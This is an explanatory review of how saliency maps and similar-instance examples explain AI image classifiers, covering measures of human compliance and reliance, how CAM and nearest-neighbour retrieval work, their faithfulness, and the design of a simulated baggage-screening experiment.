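# Saliency maps and similar-instance examples as explanations for AI image classifiers: effects on human compliance

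## What compliance with an AI classifier is and how it is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture, such as "pneumonia" for a chest radiograph or "knife" for an X-ray of a suitcase. Modern classifiers learn to assign labels from large collections of example images, and their calculations are too long and complex for a person to follow. In many workplaces, a person such as a radiologist, security officer or factory inspector still makes the final decision after seeing both the image and the program's label. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make such programs understandable to their users, have developed ways to show that person something about where the label came from.

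Two kinds of explanation are common for image classifiers. A saliency map, also called a heatmap or attribution map, is a feature-based explanation that overlays the image to mark the regions that contributed most to the classifier's output. Similar instances, also called nearest-neighbour examples, are example-based explanations that show training images resembling the one being classified. Designers add either kind hoping that people will accept the classifier's correct outputs and catch its errors. Experiments on whether people do so have given conflicting results, which are hard to compare without knowing exactly what each experiment measured.

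An officer at an airport checkpoint might see an X-ray image of a bag containing a metal object with a long handle. The classifier labels the object a wrench, which the officer has to stop. Without an explanation, the officer sees only that label. A saliency map also highlights the area around the handle, while similar-instance examples show two X-ray images of wrenches from the training data beside the bag. The officer then either accepts the output and sends the bag for a search, or overrides it and lets the bag through. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity*, compared the two explanations directly in a simulation of this task.

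### Compliance and reliance

In most studies of explanations, compliance means accepting the AI's output as one's own answer. Wang and colleagues measured it by asking participants after each bag whether they agreed with the AI's detection. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) asked participants to guess whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year, and counted as compliance every final decision that matched the AI's recommendation.

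Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use the word more narrowly. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Joachim Meyer (2004) distinguished compliance, which is acting when a warning system gives an alarm, from reliance, which is refraining from action when the system is silent. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, describe the compliant operator as someone who turns quickly from the current task to an alarm, whether it is true or false, and the reliant operator as someone who continues with other work while no alarm sounds. At the checkpoint, an officer complies by searching a bag that the classifier has flagged and relies by letting through a bag that it has not flagged.

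People's responses to alarms and to the absence of alarms can change separately because different experiences shape them. Frequent false alarms, in which the system reports a target that is not there, make operators slower and less willing to respond to the next alarm, but give them no particular reason to doubt the system when it reports nothing. Misses, in which the system fails to report a target that is there, should make operators doubt the system when it reports nothing, but give them no particular reason to doubt its alarms. A system can also mislead people when it reports no target. In the cancer-search experiments of *The message matters* (2024), participants missed more cancers when the computer aid displayed "No Recall" than when it displayed "Recall", a difference that recording only responses to alarms would not have revealed.

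Compliance and reliance can be measured separately. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, asked 80 students to inspect simulated products, which appeared as vertical bars of varying length, and to reject the faulty ones. The students first worked alone, which gave an estimate of each student's cut-off, the point at which a bar looked faulty enough to reject. An automated aid then added a red cue ("Sort out") or a green one ("Pass"). Compliance was the amount by which a red cue lowered the cut-off, and reliance the amount by which a green cue raised it.

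Most experiments on explanations ignore this distinction and combine the two responses into one agreement rate. Wang and colleagues mention the distinction but measure agreement for flagged and unflagged bags alike. Researchers who study explanations also use "reliance" loosely, to mean following an AI in general. Their standard term for accepting a wrong output, "over-reliance", therefore covers both false alarms and misses, and "under-reliance" covers rejecting any correct output. Appropriate compliance, which many authors call appropriate reliance, means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

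### Why one agreement rate is not enough

People with the same agreement rate can differ in accuracy, because the rate does not record which outputs they accepted. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with ten yes/no decisions, where the AI is right on seven. A person who accepts seven recommendations and overrides three has an agreement rate of 70%. If the seven accepted are the correct ones, all ten decisions are right. If they include all three of the AI's errors, the person has also overridden three correct recommendations, and only four of the ten decisions are right.

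In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that combined an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the specifications. Some participants could see both assessments. When the two matched, these participants followed the AI more often, although the experimenters had set it to be right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments matched. They agreed more with both correct and incorrect advice, so the higher agreement rate alone could be mistaken for evidence that the display helped.

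The remedy is to split the rate in two. Let a_c be the share of correct outputs that people accept and a_w the share of wrong outputs that they accept. Perfectly appropriate compliance would be a_c = 1 and a_w = 0. Let p be the accuracy of the AI, the share of its outputs that are correct. On a yes/no task a person can reach the right answer by two routes. One is to accept a correct output, which happens in p·a_c of all cases. The other is to override a wrong output, which happens in (1 − p)(1 − a_w) of all cases, and since there are only two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. Adding the two routes gives the accuracy of person and AI together:

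team accuracy = p·a_c + (1 − p)(1 − a_w)

Schoeffer and colleagues state the same identity in terms of shares of all decisions. It holds only when there are two options. With many categories, the formula gives an upper limit, because a person who rejects the AI's wrong label for a mushroom may still pick another wrong species.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an explanation raises a_c, the share of correct outputs people accept, from 0.90 to 0.94, and a_w, the share of wrong outputs they accept, from 0.20 to 0.40. If the classifier's accuracy is p, team accuracy changes by 0.04p − 0.20(1 − p), which simplifies to 0.24p − 0.20. The explanation therefore raises team accuracy only if p is greater than about 0.83.

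| AI accuracy (p) | Agreement, without → with explanation | Team accuracy, without → with explanation | Change in team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.830 → 0.886 | 0.890 → 0.906 | +0.016 |
| 0.80 | 0.760 → 0.832 | 0.880 → 0.872 | −0.008 |

Agreement rises in both rows, and people behave identically in both. Only the AI's quality differs, and it determines whether the explanation helps or harms. Experimenters usually choose how often the AI errs, so an explanation that encourages acceptance can look useful in a study with few AI errors and dangerous in one with many. The two acceptance rates carry over to a new workplace better than team accuracy does, though imperfectly, since people also adjust their acceptance to how reliable the AI seems.

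The example also shows that accuracy can rise without people getting better at spotting errors. The gap between a_c and a_w shrinks from 0.70 to 0.54, so the explanation has made people worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. Their accuracy still rises at p = 0.90 because accepting a good classifier's outputs more often usually improves accuracy.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, base a formal measure on this difference. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when their own judgement would have differed, and they compare each person with an ideal decision-maker who weighs all the available information correctly. Part of a person's shortfall from this ideal comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall. The rest, which they call discrimination loss, comes from following it on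 the wrong occasions.

Guo and colleagues also object to the usual definition of over-reliance, which judges each decision by its outcome. An officer who cannot make out an object, and who knows that the classifier is right nine times in ten, acts sensibly in accepting its output, but about one in ten of those acceptances will count as over-reliance. The usual definition can also lead to contradictory conclusions. A team that does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone seems to need more reliance on the AI, yet most of its mistakes may have come from accepting the AI's errors. The objection is a good one, so a value of a_w above zero does not by itself prove carelessness. A change in a_w between two groups who judged the same images still helps show what an explanation did.

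Some agreement with an AI is coincidence, because the person would have given the same answer without it. Many researchers therefore ask for one answer before the AI's output appears and another afterwards. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found that 20 used this sequence. Having both answers allows two finer measures, which *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) sets out. The first is how often people who were wrong at first switched to the AI's recommendation when it was correct. The second is how often people who were right at first kept their own answer when the recommendation was wrong.

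Schoeffer and colleagues point out that the two-step procedure differs from many real decisions, which include no step without the AI, and that people may cling to their first answer. Researchers can instead show the image and the AI's output together and include an AI-only condition, a comparison group that sees the output without an explanation. If they assign people to groups at random, coincidental agreement should be about equally common in each, and a difference in agreement between the groups then reflects the explanation.

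### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Team accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but in most workplaces some mistakes are worse than others. In baggage screening, for example, missing a knife is worse than searching a harmless bag. Douer and Meyer built such an imbalance into a simulated factory inspection. Participants gained one point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for passing a defective one. A wrong decision therefore left them three points worse off than a right one if the item was defective, and two points worse off if it was intact, so a miss counted one and a half times as much as a false alarm.

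Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of such decisions, turns these payoffs into a rule for an inspector working alone. The inspector should reject an item when its appearance is at least β times as likely for a defective item as for an intact one, where

β = (share intact ÷ share defective) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

and each cost is the full difference between the right and the wrong decision. In the experiment 40% of items were defective, so β = (0.6 ÷ 0.4) × (2 ÷ 3) = 1. With equal costs it would have been 1.5. A higher price for misses lowers the amount of evidence that the inspector should demand before rejecting an item.

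The same imbalance changes how an explanation should be judged, and its effect depends on Meyer's distinction between alarms and silence. If the classifier has flagged a bag, accepting a wrong output leads to a needless search, and overriding a correct one lets a threat through. If it has cleared the bag, these consequences are reversed. The calculation therefore has to treat the two cases separately, with p as the share of alarms that are correct for flagged bags and the share of clearances that are correct for cleared bags.

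Suppose a miss is k times as harmful as a false alarm, and the explanation raises acceptance as before, by 0.04 for correct outputs and 0.20 for wrong ones. The explanation then does more good than harm on flagged bags if 0.04·k·p is greater than 0.20(1 − p), and on cleared bags if 0.04p is greater than 0.20·k·(1 − p). The table gives the value that p must exceed.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm (k) | Flagged bags: share of alarms correct | Cleared bags: share of clearances correct |
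|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 (the simulated factory) | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.98 |

When a miss is five times as harmful as a false alarm, an explanation that encourages acceptance is worth having on flagged bags even if up to half of the alarms are false, but on cleared bags only if at least 96% of clearances are correct. Where threats are rare, most clearances will be correct because most bags are harmless, while a large share of alarms may be false, so the two values of p can differ widely. A security manager cannot make this calculation from an experiment that reports a single agreement rate for both kinds of output.

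### Reading odds ratios

Researchers often report differences in compliance as odds ratios instead of percentages. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 80% gives odds of 4. An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another, and a value of 1 means no difference. Swapping the groups inverts the ratio, so 0.5 becomes 2. Researchers usually also give a 95% confidence interval. If the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect.

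Behzad and colleagues estimated that the log-odds of complying were 0.305 higher for people who saw how confident the AI was than for people who saw only its recommendation. This corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.36 (e^0.305), which they report as a 35% increase in the odds of complying. The number of acceptances would rise by much less than 35%. If 80% of people in the comparison group had complied, the odds would rise from 4 to about 5.4, and compliance would rise from 80% to 84%. If 50% had complied, compliance would rise to 58%.

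Odds ratios can therefore make a small change near the top of the scale look large. In the invented example above, the four-percentage-point rise in a_c from 0.90 to 0.94 has an odds ratio of 1.74, while the twenty-point rise in a_w from 0.20 to 0.40 has an odds ratio of only 2.67.

The overall figure in Behzad and colleagues' study also combined opposite effects. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its confidence score were more likely to comply than people who did not if the score was high, and less likely if it was suitably low.

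### Trust questionnaires and behaviour

Asking people how much they trust an AI is a poor substitute for observing what they do, because trust is an attitude towards a system as a whole and compliance is a decision about one image. Schoeffer and colleagues argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for following an AI, because time pressure, perceived risk and confidence in one's own ability also play a part. For example, an officer with a long queue may accept outputs that seem doubtful, while one who trusts the classifier may still check every alarm because the rules require it. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* notes that researchers define compliance and reliance by observable behaviour, and that neither term implies trust as the cause.

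In Wiczorek and Meyer's product-inspection experiment, some students learned after each decision whether they had been right. Among students who used the more accurate of two aids, those who got this feedback complied more (1.1 against 0.8 on the cut-off measure) and relied on the aid twice as much (1.2 against 0.6). The two groups' trust ratings barely reflected this difference, at 3.4 and 3.3 on a five-point scale. Across all the students, trust after training correlated modestly with later reliance (r = 0.31) but not significantly with compliance.

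The baggage experiment shows a similar split between compliance and reported trust. Among participants who saw the same kind of display for every bag, those shown similar instances agreed with the AI more often than those shown no explanation, but Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between the explanation groups and the no-explanation group on any of the twelve items in a trust questionnaire.

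Trust ratings may still help explain behaviour that researchers have measured separately. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 200 people classified prices with AI support, with or without a feature-based explanation. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and greater perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer switches from a correct judgement to a wrong recommendation. But it was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a stronger sense that the AI was responsible for the outcome, both of which were associated with more such switches. The researchers varied only the explanation and measured trust by questionnaire, so the links from trust to behaviour are correlations. If they are causal, the same explanation can both reduce and increase over-reliance, and a small net effect on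 a_w could combine two larger, opposing effects.

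## How saliency maps and similar instances are made

Software makes a saliency map from the classifier's calculation on the image being classified, and finds similar instances by searching the classifier's training images. Either kind of explanation can help people accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones only if it tends to look different when the classifier is wrong. Whether it does depends largely on how the software computes it.

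### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM), which Wang and colleagues later used for the saliency maps in the baggage experiment. The method applies to convolutional neural networks, a common type of image classifier. Such a network consists of layers of units, each of which responds to one visual pattern wherever it appears in the image. Units in the later layers respond to complex patterns, such as parts of objects. For any class, meaning a label such as "wrench" that the network can assign, CAM works as follows:

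1. For each unit k in the last convolutional layer, take its feature map f_k. This is a coarse grid of numbers, in which f_k(x, y) is the strength of the unit's response at position (x, y).
2. Take the weight w_k that connects the unit to the class. The network learned these weights in training, and each class has its own set. A positive weight means that the pattern counts towards the class, and a negative weight that it counts against it.
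3. At every position, multiply each unit's response by its weight and add the results: M(x, y) = Σ_k w_k f_k(x, y).
4. Enlarge the grid M to the size of the image and lay it over the image as colours.

The network does the same arithmetic in a different order. It first adds up each feature map over all positions to get a total F_k, and then computes the class score as S = Σ_k w_k F_k. (Most networks take the average instead of the total, which changes only the scale.) Because the order of the additions makes no difference, the values of M add up to S, so the map divides the class score among the positions in the image.

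Suppose a network has only two units, each with a 2 × 2 feature map. Unit 1 responds to metal shafts and unit 2 to metal loops. The weights are 2 and −1 for "wrench", and −1 and 2 for "scissors". One bag gives these values:

| Position | f₁ (shafts) | f₂ (loops) | Wrench map: 2f₁ − f₂ | Scissors map: −f₁ + 2f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Top right | 3 | 0 | 6 | −3 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
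| Bottom right | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

A saliency map always belongs to one class, normally the one the classifier outputs. The score for "wrench" is 5 and the score for "scissors" is 2, so the output is "wrench". For the same bag, the wrench map peaks at the top right and the scissors map at the top left. Zhou and colleagues show the same effect in a photograph of a domed building, where the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlights the flat lower part.

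Real feature maps are larger than 2 × 2, but still coarse. Zhou and colleagues worked with grids of about 14 × 14, so on an image 224 pixels wide each value covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels. The smooth outlines of a finished heatmap come from enlarging the grid, so they do not indicate precision. The highlight tends to cover only the most distinctive part of an object, such as the head of a hen or the plates of a barbell.

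CAM requires a network in which the totals F_k feed directly into the class scores. Zhou and colleagues had to remove layers from existing networks and retrain them, which in most cases lowered classification performance by 1–2%. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) removed this restriction by replacing w_k with a gradient, the rate at which the class score changes as the unit's response rises, averaged over all positions. Grad-CAM then sets negative values in the map to zero, so that only evidence for the class remains. In the example above, raising f₁ at any position raises the wrench score by twice as much, so the gradient equals the weight of 2. Grad-CAM would give the same wrench map with 0 in place of −2 and −1. It also works on convolutional networks with further layers between the feature maps and the scores, although there the gradient only approximates what those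 layers do.

### Retrieving similar instances

To find similar instances, the software passes every training image through a neural network and stores a feature vector for each, a list of numbers that summarises the image. It computes the same kind of vector for the new image, measures its distance to each stored vector, and returns the k training images with the smallest distances. It usually measures straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two vectors.

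The totals F_k from a classifier can serve as a feature vector, so the vector for the bag above is (4, 3). In a real network the list is much longer, with 2,048 numbers in one widely used design. Suppose the training data hold three images:

| Training image | True label | Feature vector | Distance from (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrench | (6, 3) | √(2² + 0²) = 2 |
| B | Scissors | (3, 4) | √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 |
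| C | Wrench | (8, 6) | √(4² + 3²) = 5 |

With k = 2, the search returns B (a pair of scissors) and A (a wrench). If the designer allows only images from the predicted class, the search returns A and C, which are both wrenches. The officer then sees no sign that the closest match in the training data was a pair of scissors.

### Design choices in similar-instance displays

Whether examples come only from the predicted class is one of several choices that determine what a person sees. Three studies show the range:

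- Wang and colleagues showed two examples from the predicted class, which they found with a separate image-search library.
- Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, showed three examples from the predicted class, using features from the classifier's own last convolutional layer.
- Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, also used the classifier's own features, but showed people five examples, one from each of the five classes that the classifier rated most probable.

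Which images count as "similar" depends on the network and the layer that the features come from. A network trained to recognise prohibited items may place two knives with different handles close together, while one trained on everyday photographs may respond more to colour or outline. Nguyen and colleagues (2021) tried four layers of their classifier in a pilot study and found the last one the most effective.

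The software can compare whole images or only the objects in them. This choice matters especially for baggage because X-rays pass through objects, so everything in a bag appears at once. The baggage experiment used images from *SIXray* (Miao, Xie and colleagues, 2019), a collection of X-rays from subway stations. Miao, Xie and colleagues model each image as a sum of overlapping images, one for each kind of item. A vector for the whole image therefore mixes the wrench with the shoes and the laptop, and the nearest bag may resemble the new one mainly in its clutter. Cropping to the object solves this problem, but the software must first locate the object, and the labels on SIXray's training images give only which prohibited items are present. Cropping also discards any surroundings that influenced the classifier. Wang and colleagues describe the examples for a flagged bag as similar objects,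 not similar bags.

More examples show more of a class's variety but take longer to inspect. They also include weaker matches, especially for rare classes such as scissors, which appear in only 983 SIXray images, compared with 3,961 for pliers. If the display leaves out the distances, a poor match such as C in the table looks as relevant as a close one such as A.

Examples that come from several classes need to be shown with their true labels, the ones that people gave to the training images. Without them, a layperson may not realise that two similar seabirds belong to different species, and so may take an example that contradicts the output as support for it. True labels add nothing when every example comes from the predicted class. The labels also have to be correct. Wang and colleagues removed images with annotation errors from SIXray's 8,929 labelled images, which left 8,908.

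### What each explanation can reveal about an error

Suppose the bag in the example contains no wrench. The object at the top right is the shaft of an umbrella, and a pair of scissors lies at the top left. The wrench map highlights the umbrella, so an officer who looks there can see that a harmless object set off the alarm.

Examples from the predicted class give no such signal. If the output is "wrench", they are all wrenches, whether or not the output is right. The officer can detect the error only by noticing that the object in the bag differs from the examples. The search makes this harder because it selects the training images of wrenches that are closest to the new image, so the wrong label appears with the examples that best support it. Nguyen and colleagues (2023) drew examples from several classes because of this deceptive resemblance, and found that doing so reduced over-reliance.

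In the umbrella case, a display with one example per class would put a pair of scissors beside the wrench, suggesting another answer. Nguyen and colleagues (2023) showed, without human participants, that such examples contain information the classifier has not fully used. They trained a second network to judge whether two images belong to the same class. For each of the ten most probable classes, they multiplied the classifier's confidence by the second network's score for the nearest training image from that class. This raised accuracy on 200 bird species from 85.8% to 88.6% for their best classifier and from 62.8% to 74.6% for a weaker one. On dog breeds, the gain was about one percentage point or less. Some of the improvement must come from the second network's own training, so a person looking at the same images might not gain as much.

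Examples from several classes help only if one of those classes is the right answer. On the bird test, the right species was among the classifier's ten most probable in 98.6% of cases. But in a baggage-screening false alarm, the right answer is that the bag contains nothing prohibited. If the classifier mistakes an umbrella for a wrench, showing pictures of knives and pliers beside the wrench would not help identify the umbrella. The designer would have to add harmless objects to the search, but SIXray does not label them, even in its 1,050,302 images without prohibited items.

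Saliency maps have the opposite weakness, since they show where the classifier found its evidence but not what the correct label is. If a classifier labels a pair of pliers "wrench", the map may highlight the pliers exactly and make the label look well founded. Maps should therefore be more useful for catching alarms based on the wrong part of the image than for catching cases where the classifier finds the right object but mislabels it.

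A highlight on a harmless object is also not proof of a false alarm. Miao and colleagues applied CAM to ten networks and checked whether the peak of the map fell inside a box that people had drawn around the prohibited item. On the subset with ten harmless bags for each bag containing a prohibited item, it did so in 50% to 66% of cases, depending on the network. Even the best network varied greatly between objects:

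| Object | Peak of the map inside the object's box |
|---|---|
| Gun | 79% |
| Knife | 77% |
| Pliers | 72% |
| Wrench | 59% |
| Scissors | 40% |

The rate may be higher among bags that a network flags correctly, because a network that fails to recognise an object is also likely to highlight the wrong place. Wang and colleagues also trained their classifier on a different sample, with far more bags containing prohibited items than harmless ones. But if their maps behaved at all similarly, an officer who rejected every alarm with a misplaced highlight would also reject many correct alarms. That would lower both a_c, the share of correct outputs accepted, and a_w, the share of wrong outputs accepted.

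Neither method has an obvious picture to show when the classifier clears a bag. CAM can produce a map for any class, even one with a low score, but the officer would need a separate map for each prohibited item, and each might highlight an empty part of the bag. Similar harmless bags would not show that this bag is harmless. Wang and colleagues gave only a line of text in these cases, so people in their experiment could use the pictures to catch false alarms but not misses.

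### Faithfulness of saliency maps

An explanation is faithful if it reflects the calculation that produced the output. A saliency map can look convincing without being faithful. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) notes that an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines, produces a coherent picture unrelated to any classifier's decision. On an image of a suitcase, it would outline the objects equally well whether the classifier was right or wrong.

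In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of whether a saliency map depends on what a network has learned. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, either one layer at a time or cumulatively through the whole network, and compared the new maps with the originals. The weights hold everything the network has learned, so a map that stays the same without them cannot show what the network learned. In the second, they trained one network on correct labels and another on shuffled labels, and checked whether the maps differed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to programs that locate objects as well as name them.

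*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, reports Adebayo and colleagues' finding that maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the network's weights or training data. Guided Backpropagation produces fine pixel-level maps, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies these by a Grad-CAM map. In explaining why they chose plain Grad-CAM, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) mention that it passed the random-weights test.

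*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these tests depend on the images and the task. Guided Backpropagation also passed when the images contained more than one object and only one of them determined the label. The paper also points out that the correct map is generally unknown. Passing the test is therefore a minimum requirement, because it shows that a map depends on the network but not that it marks the right regions.

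CAM is arguably more faithful than most methods because its values add up to the class score, but this guarantee covers only the network's last step. Each response in the last feature maps depends on a wider area of the image than the block it is drawn over, so some of the evidence may lie outside the highlight. The classifier in the baggage experiment uses class-balanced hierarchical refinement, a design by Miao and colleagues that averages predictions from several levels of the network (three in their tests), so a map from one level accounts for only part of the final score.

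Wang and colleagues set the wrong outputs in the baggage experiment by hand, and they do not say how they made the saliency maps for those bags. CAM can draw a wrench map for a bag in which the classifier found no wrench, but that map would reflect a low wrench score rather than explain a false alarm.

Experimenters can test whether a saliency map's link to the classifier matters to users by also showing them a map made without the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues (2021) made such a map with a program that highlights the most conspicuous object in an image. If people decide equally well with either map, the saliency map may help simply by drawing attention to the main object.

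### Faithfulness of similar instances

Some classifiers find the nearest training images and adopt their label, so these neighbours are the actual basis of the output. A convolutional network classifies an image by applying weights it learned earlier, without searching the training images. Its nearest neighbours show which training images it represents in a similar way, but not which ones led to the output. The nearest neighbour's label can differ from the output even when both depend on the same features. In the example above, the closest training image was a pair of scissors and the output was "wrench", because the distance measure weights the two features equally and the classifier does not.

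The connection is weaker still when the features come from another network. Wang and colleagues found their examples with DeepImageSearch, a Python library by Nilesh Verma, and name neither the version nor the network they used. The library's documentation gives a different answer for each version:

- **Version 1.4:** Verma, in *Deep Image Search*, mentions only "deep transfer learning", which means reusing features that a network learned for another task, and names no network.
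- **Version 2.0:** Verma names a Vision Transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another.
- **Version 2.5:** Verma lets the user choose from more than 500 pretrained networks. The sample code selects VGG19, an older convolutional network.

Piwheels' *DeepImageSearch* page dates version 1.4 to May 2021 and versions 2.0 and 2.5 to April 2023. The researchers cite the library with the year 2021, but this does not show which version they used, because the recommended citation in the documentation for both 2023 versions also gives 2021. Version 3.0 probably came too late for the experiment, because the sample output on PyPI's *Deep Image Search* page is dated March 2026. The examples for version 3.0 use CLIP, a network that can match images with text.

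The documentation for the earlier versions does not describe a way to load the user's own classifier, so the examples that participants saw were probably the nearest according to a general-purpose network, not the classifier that screened the bags. The examples came from that classifier's training data, but they were not evidence of how it reached its output.

A separate network could still help catch errors. A classifier that labels an umbrella shaft "wrench" may also place it close to real wrenches in its feature space, so the nearest neighbours would be wrenches too. A network with different training might place the umbrella far from any wrench and return other long, thin objects instead. But this would require searching other classes, and Wang and colleagues searched only the predicted class.

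## The baggage screening experiment: how it was run

Wang and colleagues studied how explanations affect people before, during and after a run of AI errors. They fixed in advance when the AI would be right or wrong, and varied the kind of explanation, the kind of error and when explanations appeared. The US Department of Homeland Security funded the study, which ran online and was published in October 2025. The researchers registered their plan beforehand on the Open Science Framework, a public repository where they also posted detailed statistics.

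Wang and colleagues considered the simulated checkpoint suitable for members of the public because new US security officers need only a high-school education and high turnover leaves many with little experience.

### Images and detector

The X-rays came from SIXray, the subway-station collection, which Miao and colleagues license for academic use only. The scanner colours objects by material, so metal usually appears blue and anything the rays cannot penetrate appears red. Bags hold random piles of belongings, and the same type of item appears at many sizes and angles. Wang and colleagues used five kinds of prohibited item: guns, knives, wrenches, pliers and scissors. SIXray also contains hammers, but Miao and colleagues left them out of their own tests because there were only 60. Although Wang and colleagues used five kinds of item, their tutorial for participants covered six target objects.

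The detector used a design by Miao and colleagues that averages predictions from several levels of a network. Wang and colleagues trained it on 7,756 images with prohibited items and 1,500 without, and tested it on another 1,152 with and 100 without. Bags with prohibited items made up 84% of the training images, compared with less than 1% of all SIXray images. Miao and colleagues had built their design on five standard networks, but Wang and colleagues do not name the one they used, so anyone repeating the study would have to choose.

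The researchers then took test images that the detector had classified correctly and sorted them by hand into easy and hard. A bag counted as hard if its contents overlapped heavily or lay at unusual angles. They randomly drew 12 bags with prohibited items and 6 without from each group, for a total of 36 correctly classified bags.

### The sequence of 39 bags

Every participant saw 12 correct outputs, then 3 wrong ones in a row, then 24 correct ones. Wang and colleagues call these phases trust formation, trust violation and trust repair. The first was meant to build confidence in the AI, the second to damage it, and the third was long enough to show when confidence returned. For each participant, they shuffled the 36 bags with correct outputs and separately shuffled the 3 with wrong outputs.

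To create the wrong outputs, the researchers chose additional easy bags and changed the AI's result by hand. These errors were false alarms in half of the conditions and misses in the other half. The bags had to be easy because participants did not normally learn the right answer, so they could lose trust in the AI only if they noticed its errors themselves.

The researchers left out two other kinds of error to keep the design simple and help participants form a clear idea of the AI's weaknesses. In one, the AI reports the wrong item, such as a wrench instead of a knife. In the other, it finds one prohibited item but misses a second. The experiment therefore did not test saliency maps on mislabelled objects, where the maps were expected to be weak.

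The number of bags of each kind follows from these choices:

| | False-alarm conditions | Miss conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Bags with a prohibited item | 24 | 27 |
| Bags without one | 15 | 12 |
| Alarms that were correct | 24 of 27 (89%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| Clearances that were correct | 12 of 12 (100%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| All outputs that were correct | 36 of 39 (92%) | 36 of 39 (92%) |

No participant saw both false alarms and misses, so acceptance of wrong alarms can be measured only in the false-alarm conditions, and acceptance of wrong clearances only in the miss conditions.

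During the tutorial, the researchers told participants that the AI was 84.7% accurate and gave them its error rates. At that accuracy, a participant would expect about six errors in 39 bags, with about two among the first 12. The actual sequence had three errors, all after the first 12 bags.

### One trial

Participants worked in a chat window that showed the X-ray, which they could enlarge. Suppose the AI has reported a wrench. The trial then runs as follows:

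1. The participant sees the X-ray and the AI's output.
2. An explanation appears, if the participant's condition provides one for this bag. In the on-request conditions, it appears only if the participant says yes to the question "Do you want to know why AI made the detection result?"
3. The participant answers the question "Do you agree with the AI detection?" This answer is the study's measure of compliance.
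4. The participant chooses whether to open the bag. Opening it reveals every prohibited item with certainty, but delays the next bag by 10 seconds.
5. The participant gives a final answer. Anyone who opened the bag submits its true contents. Anyone who left it closed submits the AI's output after agreeing with it, or their own detection after disagreeing.

Participants are asked whether they agree with the AI's output before they can open the bag, so someone can accept a false alarm, then open the bag and finish with the right answer. A participant who rightly rejects an output can also finish with a wrong answer by naming an item that is not there. The formula for team accuracy given earlier therefore does not apply exactly here.

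At a real checkpoint, the screener usually passes a suspicious bag to a colleague and carries on. Wang and colleagues made participants wait instead, so that checking a bag would have a downside. They also limited the whole sequence to 30 minutes, displayed a countdown clock and did not reveal how many bags there would be. Participants therefore could not work out that opening all 39 would add only six and a half minutes of delay.

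### What each group saw

When the AI reported a prohibited item, participants in the saliency-map conditions saw a darkened copy of the X-ray in which the regions that contributed most to the output stood out. The caption read "This is the attention area that AI used for identifying", followed by the name of the item.

Participants in the similar-instances conditions saw two objects of the predicted class from the training data for each item the AI reported. If the AI reported a wrench, they saw two wrenches, which the caption described as similar wrenches that the AI had "learned from training". The control groups saw only the X-ray and the AI's output.

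When the AI reported nothing, neither explanation included a picture. Participants in the saliency-map conditions read that the AI "did not find any attributes that can be recognized as an illicit object". Those in the similar-instances conditions read that it "did not identify anything that looks similar to any illicit objects" from its training.

Wang and colleagues also compared three rules for when an explanation appeared: on every bag, on hard bags only, or on request. Combining two explanations, three rules and two kinds of error gave 12 conditions, and a control group for each kind of error brought the total to 14. Each of the seven rows below covers two conditions, and the last two columns show what participants could see beside the three wrong outputs.

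| Explanation | When it appeared | Beside a false alarm | Beside a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Nothing | Nothing |
| Saliency map | Every bag | Highlighted region | Sentence |
| Saliency map | Hard bags only | Nothing | Nothing |
| Saliency map | On request | Highlighted region, if requested | Sentence, if requested |
| Similar instances | Every bag | Two training objects | Sentence |
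| Similar instances | Hard bags only | Nothing | Nothing |
| Similar instances | On request | Two training objects, if requested | Sentence, if requested |

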